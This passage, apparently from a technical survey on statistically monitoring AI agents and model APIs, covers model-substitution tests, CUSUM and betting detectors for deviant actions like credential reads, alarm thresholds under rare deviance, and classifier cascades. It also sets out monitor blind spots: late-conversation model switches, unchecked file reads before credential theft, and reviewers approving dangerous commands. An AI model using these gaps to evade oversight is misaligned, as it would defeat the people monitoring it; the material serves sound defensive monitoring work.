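Many companies use a model through an API, a service that takes requests and returns the model's outputs, often without their probabilities. They can still run a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs plausibly come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues developed one to find out whether API providers really serve the model they advertise. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. The test gives both the same prompts and estimates the maximum mean discrepancy,

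MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are outputs from the reference, y and y′ are outputs from the API, and k measures how similar two outputs are. In this test, k is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the two sources are the same, outputs from different sources are as similar as outputs from one source, and the MMD is zero. The overseer can set the threshold by shuffling the outputs between the two sets many times and recording how large the estimate gets by chance.

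With 25 prompts and about ten samples per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. The MMD was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems, so a flagged service has changed but is not necessarily worse.

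*AgentProv* applies the same idea to tool choices. It gives a model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several equivalent tools, then records which one the model picks. If the reference picks three email tools 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and the monitored model picks them 40%, 50% and 10%, the statistic for that request is the sum of the squared differences, 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. With 20 requests and 50 samples of each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never flagged a model as different from itself.

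Tool choices also change less than wording when a provider adds its own instructions to the prompt. With such instructions added, *AgentProv* flagged an unchanged model 7% of the time, compared with 67% for the test of Gao and colleagues and 53% for a newer text-based test. *DiFR* (2025) describes the newer test as taking one output from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference, then checking whether the API output's ranks are evenly spread, as they should be if the models match.

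Services can legitimately differ in many ways, including added instructions, temperature and other settings, so normal behavior is a set of distributions. A test that tolerates all of them can miss real deviations. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets each test's threshold so that the test rarely flags any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With these thresholds, both text-based tests completely failed to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

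*API-TAIL* separates shifts that affect every response from oddities in a few of them. It first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the responses whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations above the value expected under the reference model. This requires the reference model's weights, but only text from the API. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never in one of the other three. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any honest service. Similarly, if an agent misbehaves in one run out of ten, its average distance from the reference may stay within the normal range, so the overseer should count outlying runs as well as averaging over all runs.

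A model's outputs also depend on what is in the conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model that continues another model's conversation can pick up that model's identifying traits, and warned that a provider could hide a substitution by switching models late in a conversation. An overseer who samples only from the middle of long trajectories could miss such a switch, so at least some test requests should start with an empty history.

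## Adding up weak evidence over many actions

An overseer who wants to stop a run midway has to weigh the evidence after every action, and the deviation may start at any point in the run. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The goal is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after behavior changes while keeping false alarms rare.

### A running total that resets at zero

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The overseer scores each action and keeps a running total of the scores. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero, and if it reaches a threshold h, the alarm goes off:

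Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ℓ(aₙ)), starting from S₀ = 0, with an alarm when Sₙ ≥ h.

The best score is again the log-likelihood ratio, ℓ(a) = ln(p(a)/q(a)), where q is the baseline and p is a model of deviant behavior.

At the earlier rates of credential reads, 0.5% for a normal agent and 3% for the deviant one, each read adds 1.79 nats to the total and every other action subtracts 0.025. It therefore takes 71 ordinary actions to cancel a single read. If the overseer sets the threshold at ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, four reads within 14 actions set off the alarm. In the long run, the total tends to climb if reads make up more than 1.4% of actions and to fall back to zero if they make up less.

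Without the reset, a long run of normal behavior would delay detection of later deviant behavior. After 1,000 normal actions, the total would average about −16 nats. If the agent then started reading credentials at the deviant rate, the total would take about 800 actions to reach the threshold. With the reset, it takes at most about 238 actions on average, however long the agent has behaved normally.

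Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, found this problem in software that lets language models reuse stored answers. Such software often counts how many times a stored answer was right and wrong, and drops it once the failures outweigh the successes. In a replay of 156 cases where a change in the facts had made a stored answer unreliable, two such counters still had about half of the answers in use at the end, while a CUSUM had 2% in use. The CUSUM dropped an answer after 67 uses on average, compared with about 4,000 for the counters.

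A CUSUM's detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average score per action after the change. For the deviant agent, the average score is the KL divergence of 0.029 nats per action, so with a threshold of 6.91 the delay is about 6.91/0.029 = 238 actions. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2026) adds a constant to this estimate to account for details such as how far the total overshoots the threshold.

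The other number is the average run length, the average number of normal actions before a false alarm. With log-likelihood ratios, it is at least eʰ, or 1,000 actions in the example. The actual average there is much higher, about 110,000 actions, or one false alarm in about 220 runs of 500 actions. Raising the threshold from ln 1000 to ln 1,000,000 multiplies the guaranteed minimum by 1,000 but only doubles the delay, to about 475 actions.

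An alarm shortly before a real problem can be useful, even if a strict test counts it as false. Cooper and Meyn give the example of a car engine that makes a noise, gradually loses power and freezes an hour later. A driver would want a warning before the engine freezes, so Cooper and Meyn penalize an early alarm by how early it comes. The same reasoning applies to an agent that collects credentials for 200 actions before it steals anything. If the overseer dates the deviation from the theft, the best possible alarm, raised while the agent is still collecting credentials, counts as false.

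### Wrong models of the deviation

The overseer rarely knows how a deviant agent will behave, so the 3% is a guess. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, showed that a wrong guess leaves the guarantee on false alarms intact. If normal actions follow the baseline q, the average of the ratio p(a)/q(a) over those actions is

Σ q(a) · p(a)/q(a) = Σ p(a) = 1,

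whatever p is. The proof that the average run length is at least eʰ uses only this fact, so it works for any model of the deviation, provided the baseline is right.

A wrong guess about the deviation slows detection. The average score per action after the change falls from D(true‖normal) to D(true‖normal) − D(true‖assumed), so the delay grows as the assumed deviation gets further from the true one. In Wu and Yang's simulations, two uncorrelated measurements became correlated, with a coefficient of 0.5. Assuming 0.4 instead reduces the evidence per observation by about 6%, and assuming 0.3 by about 21%.

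The table shows the effect on the credential example, where the deviant agent really reads credentials in 3% of its actions and the threshold stays at ln 1000:

| Assumed deviant rate | Average score per deviant action | Average delay | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.027 | about 257 actions | almost 200,000 actions |
| 3% | +0.029 | about 238 actions | about 110,000 actions |
| 10% | −0.007 | about 250 actions | about 34,000 actions |

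Assuming 2% adds only about 20 actions to the delay. Assuming 10% is riskier because the deviant agent's actual rate of 3% fits the normal rate slightly better than it fits 10%. The average score is therefore negative, and the total tends to fall even while the agent misbehaves. The alarm then depends on a chance cluster of reads. At this threshold, three reads close together are enough, so the average delay is still only about 250 actions. But false alarms are more frequent, and raising the threshold to ln 1,000,000 increases the delay to almost 1,000 actions, twice that of the correct model.

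Cooper and Meyn assume that the average score is negative under normal behavior and positive after the change. A wrong model that meets this condition still gives a usable detector, because the total keeps returning to zero before the change and climbs steadily after it. They also prove that multiplying every score by the same positive number makes no difference once the overseer adjusts the threshold.

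Wu and Yang also state that the delay is infinite when the average score after the change is negative, but Zhou, Rong and colleagues found an error in the proof and give a counterexample. Suppose a stored answer's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. A detector that adds one point for each failure and subtracts one for each success is in effect tuned to a failure rate of 95%. Its average score is negative even after the change, but it still raises the alarm, after an average of 232 uses with a threshold of 4 points and 2,172 with a threshold of 6. A detector that gives each failure seven times the weight of a success takes an average of 41 uses, with about as many false alarms as the first detector has with a threshold of 4.

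An overseer who is unsure how large the deviation will be should plan for the smallest one that matters. Zhou, Rong and colleagues prove that this choice gives nearly the best possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. If the agent in the credential example reads credentials in 10% of its actions, a detector set for 2% would catch it after about 55 actions, and one set for 10% after about 33. The added delay is small because large deviations are easy to detect anyway.

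The condition on the average score also applies to scores that are not log-likelihood ratios. Excess surprisal averages zero on normal behavior under a perfect baseline, so a CUSUM of raw excess surprisal would eventually cross any threshold even if the agent never deviated. The overseer therefore has to subtract a margin from every score. With the baseline that gave installing a package a 1% chance instead of 10%, excess surprisal would average 0.41 nats per action on normal behavior, so the margin would have to be larger than that. A deviation would then be hard to detect if it raised the average surprisal by less than the margin minus 0.41 nats.

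### Wrong models of normal behavior

An error in the baseline is more serious because the guarantee on false alarms depends on it. Suppose the overseer keeps the detector that assumes a normal rate of 0.5%, but the normal rate is really higher:

| True normal rate | Average score per normal action | Average run length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.016 | about 110,000 actions |
| 1% | −0.007 | about 4,200 actions |
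| 1.5% | +0.002 | about 1,000 actions |

At 1%, the total still tends to fall, but false alarms become about 26 times as common. At 1.5%, it tends to rise during normal behavior. A false alarm would then come after about 1,000 actions, because when the average score is close to zero, the waiting time is roughly the square of the threshold divided by the variance of a single score. With runs of 500 actions, the overseer would get a false alarm about every second run. Dividing the threshold by the average score would give a waiting time of about 3,800 actions, but this ignores random variation, which makes the total reach the threshold much sooner.

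Wrong assumptions about how deviant agents behave therefore delay detection or prevent it, while underestimating how often normal agents do something suspicious causes false alarms. The second kind of error is easier to find because the overseer has many normal runs to measure. But a measured rate can become wrong when the agent or its tasks change.

Clustered reads can also cause false alarms here. A coding agent that deploys software may need to open four configuration files in a row that contain passwords, and this alone would set off the alarm. A count over a whole run averages out such a burst, but a CUSUM is designed to react to it. The overseer can score each read based on what came before it, so that a second read during a deployment adds little. Xie recommends treating an interaction as a sequence of dependent events for this reason.

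### Betting against the baseline

A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, and its guarantee covers only the average time until that happens. Betting tests can limit the chance of ever raising one. The overseer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each action at odds that are fair if the baseline is right, so large winnings are evidence that the baseline is wrong.

The likelihood ratio gives such a bet. In the credential example, it multiplies the overseer's money by 6 after each credential read and by about 0.975 after every other action. Under the baseline, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 6 + 0.995 × 0.975 ≈ 1, so the overseer can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $1 in a fair game ever grows to $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. An overseer who raises the alarm at $1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over the whole run,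 however long it is and however often the overseer checks.

The running balance is an e-process, a quantity that never goes below zero and whose average under normal behavior is at most 1 at every stopping time. A stopping time is any moment the overseer chooses using only what has happened so far, such as the first time the balance looks alarming. This limits the chance of a false alarm even if the overseer checks the balance after every action, whereas repeating an ordinary statistical test that often makes a false alarm more likely.

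The balance in this test never resets, so normal behavior uses up the money before a deviation starts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) handles deviations that start midway with e-detectors, which start a new $1 game at every step. A detector that tracks the largest balance works like a CUSUM, while one that adds up all the balances follows the related Shiryaev-Roberts method. If either raises the alarm at 1/α, the average run length (the expected number of steps before a false alarm) is at least 1/α. This guarantee replaces the single-game test's limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

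The guarantee holds only if the bets are fair or unfavorable under the agent's true normal behavior. If the normal rate of credential reads is 1% instead of 0.5%, each bet multiplies the money by about 1.025 on average, and the chance of ever reaching $1,000 rises from less than 0.1% to about 7%. At 1.5%, a false alarm is certain if the agent runs long enough. An overseer who knows only that the rate is at most 1% can keep the guarantee by setting odds that are fair at 1%, since those odds are unfavorable at any lower rate. But the delay in catching the 3% agent then rises from 238 actions to about 525.

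Estimating the baseline from a small sample can break the guarantee in the same way. Zhou, Rong and colleagues considered a sequential test for whether a stored answer is reliable enough to replace a model's live reasoning, with a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly trusting it. The test's baseline is the accuracy of the live reasoning. When the true accuracy was 90% and the tester estimated it from 20 runs, the chance of wrongly trusting a borderline answer was 34%. With 100 runs it was 25%, and with 1,000 runs it was still 8%.

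### Repeated tests and false alarms

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares an e-process with ordinary repeated testing. Companies often have a language model score the outputs of their AI products, but this scoring model, or judge, can change when its provider updates it. Li's system therefore has the judge regularly score the same 200 items, which people have already rated. Because the items and their human ratings stay the same, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and those ratings must come from the judge.

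The streams contained 1,200 items, and the judge scored one of the fixed items at every fifth position. A common way to monitor the gap is a z-test, which checks whether a recent average differs from the normal one by more than chance would explain. When run after every observation at a 5% significance level, the z-test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams with no change in one dataset and 67% in the other. The e-process raised them on 3%, within its limit of 10% for the whole stream.

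Li also tried the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold set using 60 streams without changes. Its false-alarm rates were 8% and 3% on the two datasets. But when a new version of the judge was slightly more lenient, the test detected the change in only 8% and 40% of streams, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process. These results cover one version of the test on one kind of data, so they don't show that betting beats CUSUM in general. Repeated z-tests, however, are clearly unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

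The guarantee suits Li's setup particularly well because the system draws the fixed items at random, so the expected gap is the same at every step until the judge changes. The e-process also doesn't need the gaps to follow any particular distribution. An agent's actions are harder to bet on fairly. For example, after an agent opens one configuration file during a deployment, the chance that it opens another is much higher than 0.5%, so a bet at that average rate is no longer fair.

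An overseer who uses a language model to score an agent's actions can use old trajectories as fixed items and have the judge rescore them regularly. In Li's system, a second e-process monitors the product. If both e-processes raise an alarm, the system attributes the change to the judge unless the fixed-item alarm comes more than a set number of items after the product alarm. Li tested this by giving the judge stricter instructions, which made the product seem worse. With a limit of 300 items, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in every run on the other.

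### Letting the bets adapt

In the credential example, the overseer has to decide in advance to watch credential reads. Betting allows the overseer to change what to watch during the run, as long as each bet uses only past observations. In Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues' method, the monitor picks a function fₜ before each new observation xₜ, choosing one that it expects to be higher if behavior has changed. It then multiplies the balance by

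1 + λₜ(fₜ(xₜ) − average of fₜ over normal examples),

where λₜ sets the size of the bet. If the average is right, the expected gain under normal behavior is zero whichever function the monitor picks.

In one version of the monitor, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the data. The researchers tested it on a stream of restaurant reviews by raising the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language model proposed questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. This monitor detected the change faster than all the fixed monitors, which watch for a shift chosen in advance, except one that was given the actual difference between the two sets of reviews. The researchers also tested the method on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted before and after a known update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change faster than the fixed ones.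 The questions also showed that doctors were less often restructuring the notes or cutting unnecessary text after the update.

This could help with agent deviations that the overseer didn't anticipate. But the guarantee assumes that observations are independent, and an agent's successive actions aren't, so the method is easier to apply to whole runs on separate tasks. The guarantee is also only approximate, because the monitor estimates the normal average from examples. In the researchers' tests 30 examples were enough, but rare actions need many more, since 30 recorded actions from the coding agent would most likely include no credential reads.

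### Detecting when a model starts making things up

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied change detection to individual tokens of text. The data were 2,700 language-model answers based on source documents, in which people had marked the passages that the sources did not support. The detectors read 33 measurements for every token, including the probability that the model had given it, and had to raise an alarm as soon as possible after an unsupported passage began.

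Itkin trained a recurrent neural network, which processes tokens in order and carries information from each one to the next. Itkin calls it a learned CUSUM because its internal state accumulates evidence. For the hallucinations it detected, the network raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens on average, depending on how Itkin turned its output into an alarm. A simple linear classifier that scored each token separately took 31 tokens. A CUSUM based on normal distributions took about 41, because those distributions fit the measurements poorly.

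These delays exclude the hallucinations that the network missed. Its two versions caught only 24% and 30% of the hallucinations, and when Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate was also high, at one per 100 normal tokens. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, so an overseer would get roughly one false alarm per accurate answer while still missing most hallucinations.

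Most of the improvement came from scoring individual tokens better. A nonlinear classifier that scored each token separately cut the delay from 31 tokens to 18 and caught 40% of the hallucinations. Adding up its scores with a CUSUM cut the delay by another 4.5 tokens, and the network's use of earlier context made no clear further difference. Accumulation probably matters more for evidence as weak as credential reads. Itkin's network gained about 0.78 nats of evidence per token after a hallucination began, compared with 0.029 nats per action for the credential count.

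The remaining delay was also mostly due to the scores. According to a bound that Gary Lorden proved in 1971, when false alarms are rare, no detector can have an average delay much below

ln(average run length) / D(deviant‖normal).

Itkin estimated the divergence of the 33 measurements at 3.5 nats per token, which gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The network used less than a quarter of that information. Rescaling its output could not help, and neither extra measurements nor a modified training objective reduced the delay noticeably.

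## Setting the alarm threshold when deviance is rare

However the overseer scores a run, the share of alarms that are true depends on how common deviance is. If a share π of runs is deviant, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The credential-read alarm, set at eight reads in 500 actions, has a D of 98% and an F of 0.4%. Suppose one run in 100,000 is deviant. A million runs then include ten deviant ones, and the alarm flags nearly all of them, along with about 4,000 normal runs, so its precision is 0.2%. For half of all alarms to be true, F would have to be about one in 100,000.

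Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about break-ins at a small computer installation. Its machines log a million records a day, and two intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so two records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If its detection rate were 70% instead, 58% of its alarms would still be true, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. The anomaly detectors for which Axelsson found test results had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

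It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is per run or per action. If the overseer checks all 500 actions in a run separately and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action means it will flag about 87% of normal runs, rather than 0.4% of them.

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold. For the credential count, it works very well on paper:

| Alarm at | Deviant runs caught | False alarms per million runs | Precision |
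|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reads | 98% | about 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 reads | 93% | about 260 | 3% |
| 12 reads | 82% | about 12 | 41% |
| 13 reads | 74% | about 2 | 77% |

These figures assume actions are independent. If one normal run in 1,000 deploys software and reads 25 credential files, every row gains about 1,000 false alarms, and precision at 13 reads drops from 77% to 0.7%.

### Why benchmark scores look better

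Most published tests contain a far higher share of deviant runs than real use does. A detector that catches 90% of deviant runs and flags 10% of normal ones has an F1 of 0.90 on a test set with equal numbers of each. If only one run in 1,000 is deviant, the same detector's precision is 0.9%. *Trajectory Guard* also measured its high F1 on balanced test sets.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also contained normal runs, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the paper's own tests, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 88%, but at an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alarms would be true. That figure would rise to 11.7% if all the normal runs were ordinary and fall to 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives",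 harmless runs that resemble attacks.

The contrast is even greater in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which tested detectors on a set of runs where 87% had failed. Precision was at least 97%, but with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the main detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting precision at a stated rate of deviance. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) drops F1 and reports the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 10%. This makes detectors comparable, but 10% is high. If one run in 1,000 were deviant, even a detector that caught every deviant run would have a precision of only about 1% at that false-alarm rate.

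### Calibrating on held-out normal runs

To set a threshold from data, the overseer keeps some normal runs out of the baseline and scores them. A conformal p-value then ranks each new run among them:

p = (1 + number of held-out runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of held-out runs. If 4 of 999 held-out runs score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain the guarantee: a new normal run gets a p-value of α or less with a probability of at most α. This holds however crude the baseline is, as long as the new run comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A poor baseline therefore leads to missed deviations but not to extra false alarms.

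The guarantee takes a lot of data, however, because the smallest possible p-value with n held-out runs is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 held-out runs. The guarantee also holds only on average over the held-out sets the overseer might have collected. With 99,999 runs, the alarm goes off when a new run scores higher than all of them, and there is a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above one in 100,000. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of held-out sets, but these are larger. With 1,000 held-out runs, the smallest rises from 0.1% to about 0.46%.

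To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the overseer needs n runs without an alarm, where (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ is at most 5%. That takes 299,572 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for the equivalent problem of ruling out rare harmful outputs. As an approximation, if n runs produce no alarms, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

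The overseer could instead limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method for this, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, works with conformal p-values. If m is the number of runs tested and q is the acceptable share of false alarms, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k lowest p-values are all at most qk/m, and flags those k runs. But to flag 20 of a million runs with q at 50%, the p-values have to be at most one in 100,000, which again requires about 100,000 held-out runs.

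A held-out set of 300,000 runs would also contain about three deviant ones, probably with very high scores. Like deviant runs in the baseline's records, they make the alarm less sensitive. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that this happens because they inflate the p-values of new runs. If the threshold is the highest held-out score, a single deviant run can set it, so someone should check the highest-scoring runs by hand here too.

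A score with too few levels may leave no usable threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trained 48 versions of a monitor that warns of agent failures and allowed each a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. On the test runs, 25 of the monitors never raised an alarm. Successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that raising alarms only at that level would still have exceeded the limit, so the threshold had to be set above it.

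New tasks can also break the calibration. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which calibrates robot alarms on successful runs, notes that the guarantee is only approximate for tasks new to the robot. For agents, the approximation can be very bad. Abbasi and colleagues' classifier flagged 12% to 32% of normal runs in familiar domains, such as banking or email, but 50% to 72% when the domain and all its tools were new.

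### When runs are correlated

The figure of 300,000 assumes independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to go well or badly together. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is now the average number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, found correlations in success of 0.25 to 0.81 in six of seven collections of agent runs. One collection had 520 runs on 13 command-line tasks, which carried about as much information as 30 independent runs.

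Suppose the 300,000 held-out runs cover 3,000 tasks with 100 runs each, and ρ is 0.25. The design effect is then 25.75, so the runs are equivalent to about 11,650 independent ones. If none of the 300,000 runs sets off the alarm, the overseer can conclude only that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 3,900. Alarms may be less correlated than success, and Kaur warns that the correction is a rough approximation, but ignoring the correlation is risky. Gan and colleagues tested a standard guarantee that assumes independence on a language model that decides which runs people no longer need to read. In one collection, the model's error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resampled datasets instead of the guaranteed 5%.

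Gan and colleagues address this by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs when estimating the error. This does not help an overseer whose held-out runs never set off the alarm, because none of the resamples will contain an alarm either. The safe choice is to count only one run per task, which means finding 300,000 different tasks.

### Reviewing the highest-scoring runs

Few overseers will have that much data, so most must accept either false alarms or an unproven threshold. They can rank all runs by score and review as many of the top ones as reviewers have time to read. In the credential example, about 273 of a million runs have at least ten reads, and reviewing them would catch nine of the ten deviant runs on average. A precision of 3% may be acceptable if a stolen key costs far more than 273 reviews.

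Ranking limits the reviewers' work without any calibration, but it doesn't limit the number of deviant runs they miss. If one normal run in 1,000 deploys software and reads 25 credential files, those runs fill the first 1,000 places in the ranking, and the reviewers will probably see no deviant runs. A fixed number of reviews is also too many in a quiet month and too few if hundreds of runs turn deviant at once.

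The reviewers may fail to recognize a deviant run when they see one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and in each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers did not know what the study was measuring and were not working on their own projects, so reviewers who know that a run has a high score would probably do better, although 97% of the runs in their queue would still be normal.

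### Cheap filters before costly review

Claude Code's classifier checks potentially risky actions in two stages. A language model first decides quickly whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the decision is to block, the model reconsiders the action, this time reasoning before it decides. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, though there were only 52 of these.

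The second stage receives only what the first stage flags, so it can remove alarms but not add any. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that, in software that searches websites for security holes, the system's detection rate therefore cannot exceed that of its first stage. The first stage should have few misses, even if it raises many false alarms.

Using two stages does not solve the base-rate problem either. If one checked action in 100,000 is dangerous, then with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, only about 0.2% of flagged actions are dangerous. This is tolerable in Claude Code because a false alarm does little harm. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The software stops the agent and asks a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

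Filtering also makes monitoring cheaper. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules were enough to classify 74% of agent steps at no cost, which cut spending on language-model review by 74%. The saving hardly changed when the share of rogue runs rose from 1% to 20%. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, as the first stage. The combination typically performed as well as a language-model monitor alone, at a half to a third of the cost.

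### Combining detectors with different errors

If two detectors make independent errors and the alarm requires both to fire, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of cases are positive. The first detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and the second catches 85% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Together they catch 76.5% with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and precision rises to 57%, from 14% with the first detector alone.

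For the credential alarm, adding an independent second detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% would lower the combined false-alarm rate to one in 100,000. If the second detector caught 90% of deviant runs, both would flag 88% of them, and nearly half of the alarms would be true. Neither detector would need to be especially good, and the overseer could check each false-alarm rate with a few thousand independent runs.

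Independence is much harder to check. A second detector that watches for unusual network traffic would probably flag software deployments too. If one normal run in 1,000 sets off both alarms for this reason, the combined false-alarm rate cannot fall below one in 1,000. *Agentic Security* shows that the gain disappears when the second detector repeats all the errors of the first.

Using a different language model may not be enough to make the errors independent. Abbasi and colleagues gave two models the same monitoring instructions, and the models' flags agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of this agreement arises because both models were right. Still, a detector that reads a different log seems more likely to make different mistakes.

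### Lower thresholds for more harmful actions

A miss matters more when the agent can do more damage. Kaur derives a rule for deciding whether to release a model, and the same reasoning applies to alarms. The overseer should raise an alarm when the odds that a run is deviant exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. To get those odds, the overseer multiplies the initial odds, here one in 100,000, by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

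With the credential example's rates over 500 actions, the best threshold is 13 reads if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, 10 reads if it is 1,000 times as bad, and 8 if it is 100,000 times as bad. The original alarm, with its precision of 0.2%, is therefore reasonable for an agent that could do enormous damage. But this calculation requires knowing how often a deviant agent reads credentials and how common deviance is, and the overseer usually has to guess both.

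Claude Code applies a simpler version. Tools that only read or search skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. This prevents false alarms on routine work, but it works only when the harm is visible in a single action. An agent could open a credential file unchecked with the file-reading tool, and the classifier could not stop the theft until the agent tried to use the credentials or send them elsewhere.

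## Updating the baseline as the agent changes

A threshold that worked on last month's runs can fail this month even if the agent hasn't misbehaved, because its normal behavior changes. The overseer then has to update the baseline, but the new baseline may count a deviation as normal.

### Harmless causes of change

Suppose the coding agent's baseline records 47 actions per run, with file reads making up 32% of actions and credential reads 0.5%. Each of these harmless changes would make it wrong:

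| Cause | What happens | Effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent needs a third fewer actions | Actions per run fall from 47 to 31 |
| New tool | Two calls to a code index replace ten file reads | File reads fall from 32% to 13% of actions |
| New mix of tasks | Software deployments rise from one run in ten to one in five | Credential reads rise from 0.5% to 1% of actions |
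| Memory | The agent searches its notes six times per run | Actions rise to 53, and 11% of them are of a new kind |

The drop of a third matches a customer's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on financial-modeling tasks, reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Accuracy rose at the same time. Even small upgrades can change an agent's behavior. Anthropic's *Migration guide* calls the move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 "mostly drop-in" but notes three differences in how the model behaves as an agent.

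Some new versions of an agent behave much like the old ones. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) gave three models the same persona, memory and rules and ran 5,760 compliance tests. Some switches between models changed the agent's behavior significantly, and others did not. All three models' self-reports indicated full compliance, so the overseer cannot detect a change by asking the agent.

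A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated a test on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. An effect that had averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was zero in all eight runs in June. An unannounced update probably explains the change, though the evidence is indirect.

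A baseline built before a tool was added gives that tool a probability of zero, so the agent's first use of it has infinite surprisal. Agents may also switch between existing tools when one becomes unreliable. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) silently changed which group of tools worked, and found that agents settled into a few recurring routines that differed from agent to agent.

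The effect of memory depends heavily on the model. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on series of 16 to 32 tasks in simulated applications, such as cinema booking. GPT-5.4 looked up its past records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 6.41 times, although both made 13 to 14 calls to the application itself. GPT-6 Astra averaged 78 out of 100 with memory and 26 without it, so a baseline of outcomes from an agent's first days would soon be outdated. When an application changed without notice, the average number of tool-use rounds per task rose from 10.7 to 12.7, then fell to 11.2 by the fourth task.

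### Fixed and moving limits

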